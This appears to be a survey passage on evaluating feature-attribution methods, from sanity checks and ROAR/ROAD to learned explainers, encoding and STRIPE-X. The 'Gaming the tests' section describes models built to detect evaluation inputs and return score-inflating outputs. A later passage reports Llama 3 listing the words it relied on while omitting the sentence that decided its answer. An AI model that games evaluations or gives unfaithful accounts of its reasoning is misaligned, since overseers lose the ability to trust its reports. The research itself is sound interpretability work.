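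They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks had to differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, each from a different group of five classes, and labelled the pair by the photograph from the first group. An espresso next to a baboon, for example, was labelled "espresso". Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso when it was trained. So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in at least some tasks. The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, however, and people who use guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs may still get the same map from a trained network and a random one.

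Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the weight-randomization test to rank methods. Binder had helped to develop LRP, which tends to do badly on the test. On three image classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers randomized the weights, but better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the output fell.

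One reason for the conflict is noise. SSIM, a common measure of how similar two maps look, depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for two maps of random noise. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, whatever their weights. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose random weights connect two equal-sized groups of units to the next layer, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. Binder and colleagues proved that when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In networks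 with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing one layer can leave even the output much the same, so a faithful map should also stay much the same.

Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that a larger change in the map doesn't mean the method is better. Adebayo and colleagues had presented the test in much the same way, as a check for ruling methods out.

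### Masked images and retraining

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with other methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how fast the class probability fell. But deletion leaves large grey areas in a photograph, which put it outside the training distribution, the range of inputs that the network learned from. Training did not determine how the network should respond to such an image, so the probability may fall because the deleted pixels mattered or only because the image is unlike the training images.

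Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the unfamiliar look of the images had caused about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost.

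Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is meant to separate the two effects. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the method being tested, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. These networks should lose more accuracy when the ranking is better. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and percentage, on three collections of photographs, and compared the results with those from removing pixels at random or by edge strength.

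"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (2019) tests a feature ranking by removing the top-ranked features, retraining the model and measuring how far accuracy falls. It first checks this procedure on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features are informative, using the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all the useless features were gone.

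The table gives the accuracy on two of the collections after removal of the top 90% of pixels. Lower is better for the method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% |
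| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing the pixels ranked highest by any of the three basic methods. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. On Food 101, networks trained without its top 90% of pixels still reached 83.14% accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, they use gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those gradients and VarGrad takes their variance.

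The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as unimportant. When they squared the scores before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone helped much less than SmoothGrad-Squared, whose gains they could not explain.

ROAR also tests a new network, not the one that produced the maps. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that uses only feature x₁ when another feature, x₂, would serve equally well. A map that gives x₁ all the credit is correct. But removing x₁ doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, because that network can use x₂, so the map scores badly on ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, and the original network may not have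 used all of that information.

### Information in the shape of the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another way ROAR can leak the answer to the retrained network. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR replaces them with grey. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

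Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for the complete photographs. Because random masks contain no information about the class, ROAR's comparison with random removal is biased against any method whose masks depend on the image's class.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

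The new filling changed how the methods ranked. When Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four versions if they removed the most important pixels first, and the best if they removed the least important first. With the new filling, it was the best in both cases. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

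The filled images also more closely resemble natural images, so retraining the network matters less. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

ROAR and ROAD ranked SmoothGrad and VarGrad in opposite orders. In ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found SmoothGrad useless and VarGrad excellent, while in ROAD the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came first of the four and the VarGrad version last. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a later benchmark with many measures, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found no substantial gain in faithfulness from either. The data sets differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but one of these tests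 alone is not a sound basis for choosing a method.

ROAR and ROAD are both also sensitive to blur. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this bias is persistent, and in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), blurring a method's maps was enough to improve its ROAR result. ROAD also works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, because its filling depends on neighbouring pixels being similar.

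### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant vector m to every input image and subtracted w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w is the unit's weights. The two changes cancel, so every activation and output stays the same. They argued that the attribution should stay the same too, and called this requirement input invariance.

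Shifting the input can change the gradient times input score even when the output stays the same. For f(x) = 3x at x = 1, the output is 3 and the score is 3. If we subtract 1 from every input and adjust the bias to compensate, the function becomes 3x + 3 and the input becomes 0. The output and gradient are still 3, but the score is 0.

Kindermans and colleagues did the same with handwritten digits, using one network that received pixel values from 0 to 1 and another that received values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because black moved from 0 to −1 with the image, but the maps differed when the constant added was a pattern of checkered boxes. They also chose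 a shift that made several methods' maps for a digit show a hand-drawn cat. People can also build models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide a feature that the models use.

Integrated gradients fails because of its baseline. A baseline of zero means a black image in one coding of the digits and a white one in the other, so the two maps are based on comparisons with different images. If the user adds the same constant to both the image and the baseline, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the map, whether the constant is a single number or a picture of a cat. The danger is that users often leave the baseline at a default value without checking what it means in their data. Kindermans and colleagues thought that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in an audio or language model.

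Guided backpropagation passed this test, but it had earlier failed to respond when the network's weights were randomized. A method that doesn't respond to relevant changes can easily pass a test that only checks whether it ignores an irrelevant one.

### Planted shortcuts

Attribution maps became popular partly because they seemed to expose shortcuts, such as the snow behind the wolves in LIME's best-known example. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the maps reveal it, but they must first confirm that the network uses it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) presented an early benchmark with planted features. Zhou and colleagues objected that a network trained to recognise backgrounds could ignore a foreground object that also predicted the label, so a method might be right to assign the object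 no importance.

Their own solution was to relabel photographs of two similar bird species by coin toss, so that nothing in the pictures predicted the label. They then altered every photograph with one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that does much better than 50% on new photographs must be using the alteration. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r, a network that ignores the alteration can't expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r.

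Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For those 70, they calculated what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the altered region. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%.

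The methods often found a watermark that was present but missed that its absence could also matter. A network can recognise the unmarked class by the missing watermark, so the empty corner is part of the reason for its answer. Masking that corner, however, changes little. No method reliably detected fainter alterations, which are the ones people most need help with.

The 100% target is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the rest of the photograph rarely changes the predicted class, but the rest may still raise or lower the score that the map explains. That could account for some of the attribution outside the region, but probably not for results not far above those of a random map.

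Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A network with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text, and many people read them as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, although no other words predicted the label.

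In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert someone to a network's reliance on a shortcut if that person didn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes made the network predict the first class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks for comparison, and for these it happened less than 10% of the time.

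When the analyst knew the shortcut and had images that contained it, attribution maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The maps also highlighted the planted feature in networks that did not rely on it. When the analyst had only images without the shortcut, none of the methods, including influence functions, which rank training examples, could reliably distinguish a network that relied on the shortcut from a normal one.

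That last failure is partly a limit of local explanations rather than a sign that they are unfaithful. A faithful map highlights the pixels that produced the output, so it cannot highlight a hospital tag that is absent from the X-ray. LIME could reveal the snow because the photographs contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Each saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the faulty networks if they had not heard about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different measure and concludes that some explanations may be able to reveal an unknown shortcut.

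### Regions that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test that doesn't require knowing what a network has learned to use. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and processed each one separately, with its own classifier at the end. No connection leads from the other three photographs to the output for the top left one, so any attribution for that output outside the top left is wrong. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right to detect methods that highlight everything that looks like the class.

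Grad-CAM failed in this way because it weights each feature map by an average gradient and applies that weight to the whole grid. A feature map that responds to dogs therefore highlights both dogs, although only one affected the output. RISE gave good maps for about half the grids and noisy ones for the rest. When few masks separate two regions, a pixel without influence gets credit for the influence of pixels that were visible at the same time. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, far fewer than Petsiuk and colleagues had, which would have made the noise worse.

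Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored almost perfectly. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the gradient is zero wherever the input has no connection to the output. Occlusion also did well, for the similar reason that covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output.

The order was reversed on grids that an ordinary network processed as a whole. Grad-CAM placed most of its attribution on the correct photograph, while gradient methods scattered theirs over all four. But Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network from the final feature maps to the output, while the gradient methods had to explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the same final feature maps, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM.

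Blurring the finished maps also helped. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the input pixels then did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring improved gradient times input on VGG11 too, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, which recentres the activations in each layer. Rao and colleagues could identify only attributions that were certainly wrong. They could not tell whether a map highlighted the right pixels within the correct photograph.

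## Networks trained to produce explanations, from 2017

LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and optimized masks start from scratch for every input, running the target model hundreds or thousands of times to produce one explanation. Researchers train a learned explainer only once, then use it to explain many inputs. It is also called an amortized explainer, because the computation used in training is spread across all the later explanations.

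Learned explainers can be much faster than SHAP. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP needs about 27 seconds to explain one photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. On census records with 13 features, SHAP took 0.99 seconds per record, while a learned explainer called CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds. CoRTX was less accurate, with an error of 0.007 compared with SHAP's 0.0021. Chuang and colleagues warn that a learned explainer can be less accurate on any one input because it fits a general pattern over all of them.

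### Mask networks and selectors

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal trained a network to output the kind of mask that Fong and Vedaldi had found by 300 steps of gradient descent per image. For an image x, a class c and a mask m, the loss is

λ₁ · TV(m) + λ₂ · mean(m) − log f_c(x masked by m) + λ₃ · f_c(x masked by 1 − m)^λ₄.

The first term, TV, penalizes ragged masks, and the second penalizes large ones. The third term is small if the part of the image that the mask keeps is enough for the classifier to predict the class, and the fourth is small if the rest of the image is not enough. The loss therefore combines Fong and Vedaldi's preservation and deletion games.

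CXPlain, which Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen published in 2019, learns from ready-made answers. For each training example, a program hides one feature at a time and records how much the target model's error rises. Dividing each rise by the total gives a share ωᵢ for every feature. The explainer outputs its own shares aᵢ and learns to minimise

Σ ωᵢ · log(ωᵢ / aᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of shares match. CXPlain is in effect a fast imitation of occlusion, so for OR at (1, 1) it has no rise in error to divide.

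Both methods run the target model on masked inputs that are unlike its training data. Two other designs, L2X and INVASE, avoid this by training a new network, the predictor, to make predictions from masked inputs. A second network, the selector, selects which features the predictor receives.

Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain* (2018). For each input, L2X looks for k features that have the highest mutual information with the output y, meaning that knowing them reduces the uncertainty about y the most. Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large input, but any predictor q gives a lower bound on it. L2X therefore trains both networks together to maximise the average of

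log q(y | x ⊙ s),

where s is a string of ones and zeros with at most k ones. The bound is exact when q gives the true probability of y for the selected features. Choosing features is an all-or-nothing step without a gradient, so L2X uses a smooth approximation to it during training.

INVASE, by Jinsung Yoon, James Jordon and Mihaela van der Schaar (2018), replaces the fixed k with a penalty. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of selection, and the two networks maximise the average of

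log q(y | x masked by s) − λ · (number of features selected).

The number of features can then differ between inputs. INVASE also trains a third network on complete inputs. That network makes training less noisy but doesn't change which solution is best.

The y in these formulas can be either the true label or the target model's output. The method explains the target model only if y is that model's output. With the true label, it finds features that predict the label, whether or not any particular network uses them.

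### Encoding

Joint training has a serious flaw, because the selector can convey the class through the position of the pixels it selects. Suppose a collection of photographs has two equally common classes, A and B, every photograph has black corners, and the selector may pass only one pixel to the predictor. The selector classifies the whole photograph, then selects the top left corner for A and the bottom right corner for B. The pixel is black either way, but the predictor also receives its position. After joint training, the predictor predicts A for one position and B for the other, and is always right. The objective log q is then 0, its highest possible value, so training never pushes the selector towards better pixels, and the user gets a black corner as the explanation.

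This failure is called encoding, because the selection works as a code for the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it on handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. When L2X could select only one pixel, its predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

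Jethani and colleagues also proved that encoding is the best solution for methods such as INVASE under fairly common conditions. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the objective is highest when the selector picks no more than one feature per input. If the class is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities.

The selector can also use a feature without including it in the explanation. For example, when patients with chest pain have a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, an abnormal result means that a heart scan will help predict survival, while after a normal result a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the image and then leave the result out, because the predictor can infer whether it was normal from which image it receives. Jethani and colleagues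 call troponin a control flow feature.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor without the selector. The predictor maximises the average of

log q(y | x masked by r),

where a coin toss decides whether the random mask r keeps each feature. The selector has the same objective as in INVASE, but it can't influence how the predictor learns. In the example with black corners, the predictor meets a black corner equally often with both classes, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Selecting a corner then earns the selector log 0.5, or about −0.69, and it can do better only by selecting pixels that differ between the classes.

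EVAL-X tests selectors with the same kind of predictor, trained on randomly masked inputs. The predictor classifies inputs that contain only the features a selector chose. If its accuracy is far below that of the selector's own predictor, the selector was probably encoding the prediction in its choice of features. ROAR can't detect this, because its retrained network can learn the code.

| Method (handwritten digits) | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
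|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

BASE-X is a control that trains both networks jointly but otherwise uses REAL-X's penalty and optimization, so the gap between the two comes from the joint training. On artificial data in which one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, L2X in 24 to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which were up to 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

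On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% with its own predictor to 54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came second with 2.29.

The EVAL-X scores somewhat favour REAL-X, because REAL-X's own predictor is trained on the same kind of random masks. Training on these masks also prepares EVAL-X poorly for very small selections. A random mask of a digit keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 330, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate when it receives a single pixel. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each set of features and found similar evaluations. The radiologists' ranking avoids both problems, but it measures how plausible the explanations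 look to experts.

### Gaming the tests

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues found two simple ways to encode a label and still pass EVAL-X. Their classifier labelled 92.5% of movie reviews correctly. The first method used only the classifier's predicted label, and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X got 83.7% of the labels right from ten such words and 92.4% from 100. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than ten points as a sign of encoding, so selections of ten or 100 words passed, while single-word selections, at 61.5%, failed.

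The second method searched each review for any word that made EVAL-X return the desired label. With access to the EVAL-X network, one word was enough. To test the method without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four similar networks on the same data and used their combined vote instead. Selections of 50 or more words then also made EVAL-X return the desired label.

The first method is more informative than selecting a black corner, because words typical of positive reviews carry information about a review. But it would give the same explanation for any classifier that predicted the same label, so it can't show how this classifier reached its answer.

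Tests that query the target model directly can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues added a second network that recognised whether an input was a complete review, an extracted explanation or the text left over. Complete reviews went to the original classifier. For the other two, the program returned whatever output gave the best score. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how much the predicted label's probability falls when the explanation is removed. It rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews had not changed.

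### A definition of encoding

Up to this point, researchers had recognised encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition. Let v be a set of features, a their values in one input, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the explainer selects exactly v. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

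P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

In words, the explainer's choice of features reveals something about the output that the features' values do not. In the corner example, class A has a probability of 0.5 given that the top left corner is black, and a probability of 1 given also that the selector chose that corner. An explainer that always selects the same features never encodes, because its choice reveals nothing about the output.

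The definition can be used to check whether a test detects encoding. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explainer that selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 is encoding, because its choice reveals c. ROAR doesn't detect this and gives the explainer a perfect score, because the remaining coins don't help predict the label.

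EVAL-X does better, but it still scores the encoding explainer above one whose selection doesn't encode the label. Its score here is the average log probability of the label given only the selected values. The value of a alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. The coin that the encoding explainer selects matches the label 90% of the time, so this explainer scores 0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3 = −0.44. An explainer that always selects a, and so doesn't encode the label in its selection, scores −0.61.

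Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In this example, it consists of c and the coin that c makes relevant. But if the user allows only one feature, that explanation is out of reach and the encoding one wins. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · I(E_v; y | x_v = a),

where I is the average mutual information between the choice and the label once the selected values are known. It is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode. With α = 20, the value they used, the four explainers score as follows.

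| Selection | EVAL-X | Information from the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant coin | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant coin only | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

REAL-X can also encode. Puli and colleagues built images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour. In the earlier experiments on artificial data, REAL-X could select as many features as it needed, and it always included the control flow feature. A tight limit on the size of an explanation can therefore reintroduce encoding.

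They also tested the language model Llama 3 on short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Llama 3 had to predict the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied to the movie. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any explanation without encoding reaches on this task.

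STRIPE-X uses trained networks to estimate the probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can penalize a good explanation. A good score also rules out only encoding. The explainer that always selects *a* doesn't encode, but it always leaves out *b* and *c*.

### FastSHAP

Selectors list features but don't measure how much each one contributed. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Using exact Shapley values as training targets, as CXPlain uses measured changes in error, would have required far too much computation, so they trained the network with the regression behind KernelSHAP instead.

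With v(S) again standing for the output when only the features in S are present, the Shapley values for one input are the scores φᵢ that minimise the average of

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )²,

where the sum runs over the features in S and the program draws S with KernelSHAP's weights. The scores must also add up to v(all) − v(∅), a condition called efficiency. FastSHAP replaces the unknown numbers φᵢ with the outputs φᵢ(x, y; θ) of a network with weights θ, and minimises the same expression averaged over inputs x and classes y as well as sets S. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise the expression for each input separately. The best explainer therefore outputs exact Shapley values, although nobody ever showed it one.

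FastSHAP can enforce efficiency by correcting the network's scores. It subtracts their sum from v(all) − v(∅), divides the difference by the number of features, and adds the result to every score. This moves the scores to the nearest point on the plane where the sum is correct. The true Shapley values lie on that plane, so the correction always brings the scores closer to them unless the sum was already right.

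For AND at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each input alone leaves the output at 0. Only two sets have a finite weight, {1} and {2}, and they are equally likely, so the loss is

½ φ₁² + ½ φ₂², with φ₁ + φ₂ = 1.

Substituting 1 − φ₁ for φ₂ and setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.5. The loss there is 0.25, compared with 0.5 at 1 and 0. If a half-trained network outputs 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.4 too low, and the correction changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.6. Without the efficiency condition, the minimum would be at 0 and 0.

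FastSHAP works with any definition of v(S). By default, it uses a surrogate, a second network that receives x with a special mask value in place of the missing features and learns to match the target model's output on the complete x. Many complete inputs share the same visible features, so the surrogate's best prediction is the target model's average output over them. The surrogate needs only one run per feature set, and it has been trained on masked inputs.

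The surrogate also changes what the scores mean. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the target model uses only x₁. The surrogate can predict the output from either feature, so each gets half the credit, even though changing x₂ would not change the target model's output. Jethani and colleagues present this as a strength, because the scores reflect the information in each feature. Finding out which inputs the network uses requires another v(S), such as one that replaces the features outside S with baseline values. FastSHAP was about as accurate with baseline values.

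On four data sets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed at least 600 runs of the target model to get as close to the true Shapley values as FastSHAP did in one pass. The best method without a learned explainer needed at least 200 runs. Nobody could calculate the true values for photographs, so Jethani and colleagues removed the highest-scoring regions first, or kept only those regions, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. These are the results for CIFAR-10.

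| Method | Removing top regions (lower is better) | Keeping top regions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The network used to evaluate the altered images had been trained on randomly masked images, much as FastSHAP's surrogate had. This similarity gave the first two methods an advantage. FastSHAP also skipped the efficiency correction on photographs, so its scores there could not be exact Shapley values.

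KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 of these photographs. FastSHAP took about two and a half seconds but first needed 694 minutes of training, so it saves time over KernelSHAP only after about 1,500 photographs. Grad-CAM needs no training and took 23 seconds for 1,000 photographs, so FastSHAP would save time over Grad-CAM only after about two million. On Imagenette, which has larger photographs, FastSHAP saves time over KernelSHAP after about 135.

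FastSHAP trains its surrogate separately from the explainer, so the surrogate can't learn to decode a prediction from the explainer's choice of features, as can happen in L2X. Its scores still depend on the class the user asks about. Keeping only the regions that score highest for "dog" can raise the predicted probability of "dog" above its value for the whole photograph. Neil Jethani, Adriel Saporta and Rajesh Ranganath addressed this problem, known as label leakage, with a variant called FastSHAP-KL in *Don't be fooled* (2023).

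### Learning from noisy labels

FastSHAP runs its surrogate or the target model at every training step. Ian Covert and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, showed that an explainer can learn from cheap, inaccurate estimates calculated in advance. The loss is the squared distance between the explainer's scores and a rough estimate φ̂, summed over the training inputs:

Σ ‖φ(x, y; θ) − φ̂(x, y)‖².

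If the estimates are right on average, their random errors add the same expected amount to the loss whatever the explainer outputs, so the minimum stays at the true values. For example, adding the two inputs of an AND function in a single random order gives them scores of 0 and 1, or of 1 and 0. Each of these labels is wrong, but the output with the smallest average squared error is the correct 0.5 and 0.5. If the estimates are wrong in a consistent direction, the explainer learns that bias too.

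An explainer with a low average error can still be badly wrong about one input. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example in which a learned explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" in a negative review of a pizzeria, although the phrase had contributed to the prediction. The paper's method is designed to detect such cases and uses more computation on them.

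They tested two warning signs: disagreement among 20 explainers trained from different random starting points, and the explainer's error as predicted by a separate network. Both worked on tables and text. For the half of the census records with the lowest predicted error, the mean squared error was below 0.003, compared with 0.014 for all records. For a classifier of toxic text, the figures were 0.007 and 0.032. The difference was smaller for a table of news articles, at 0.025 and 0.032.

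When the warning sign exceeds a threshold, the program also calculates an estimate by sampling and combines the two:

λ · (learned explanation) + (1 − λ) · (sampled explanation).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used separate data to fit one λ for each group of inputs with similar warning levels. On two of the four data sets, the sampled estimate was less accurate than the learned one, so using it alone increased the error. Combining the two estimates still reduced the error, because their errors partly differ. The fallback takes a lot of computation, since sampling 12 orders for a text of 100 tokens requires 1,201 runs of the target model.

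These errors measure how far the explainer's scores are from Shapley values computed with many more runs. A small error means that the explainer closely reproduces the slower method's scores, including its faults, such as giving AND and OR the same scores.

### Explanations without the target model

All the methods above need to run the target model, at least during training. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to avoid this in *ExplainerPFN*. Their network takes a table of inputs and the target model's recorded predictions, and estimates Shapley values for each row. It is meant for cases such as a bank releasing its decisions but not its model.

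ExplainerPFN learned entirely from artificial data. For each training task, a program sampled a random causal graph, generated a table from it, trained a small neural network on the table and calculated that network's Shapley values. Over many such tasks, the explainer learned to predict those values from the network's inputs and predictions alone.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real data sets and compared its scores with the Shapley values of a random forest. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. They also trained ordinary surrogates on a few rows, with the true Shapley values supplied. With ten such rows, the best type of surrogate had a median correlation of 0.52, though ExplainerPFN did better on four data sets. For the random forest, no surrogate trained on two rows had a correlation above 0.42, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich write that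 two rows can be enough for high accuracy. ExplainerPFN got worse as the number of features grew, and it often got the relative sizes of features' effects wrong.

The main limit would remain even with a better-trained network. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, a model that uses only x₁ produces the same records as one that uses only x₂. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and describe their scores as "true to the data" rather than to the model. The scores can suggest where an auditor should look, but they can't establish that a particular bank's model uses a customer's sex.

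### Vision-language models

In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues applied FastSHAP's approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, they wanted to measure how far such a model relies on what is usually true instead of on the picture, for example by calling a banana yellow when the one in the image is not. They defined v(S) as how far the tokens in S move the model's answer towards the one it gives without the image. A score called LPB then combines the average Shapley values of the text and image tokens.

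FastSHAP assumes a fixed number of features, and running a large model at every training step would have taken too much compute. The new version, Seq2SHAP, handles inputs of any length and learns from noisy KernelSHAP estimates, as Covert and colleagues had proposed. Its input is the target model's activations from a middle layer. Each explanation needs two runs of the target model and one of the explainer. This took 0.13 seconds, 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples.

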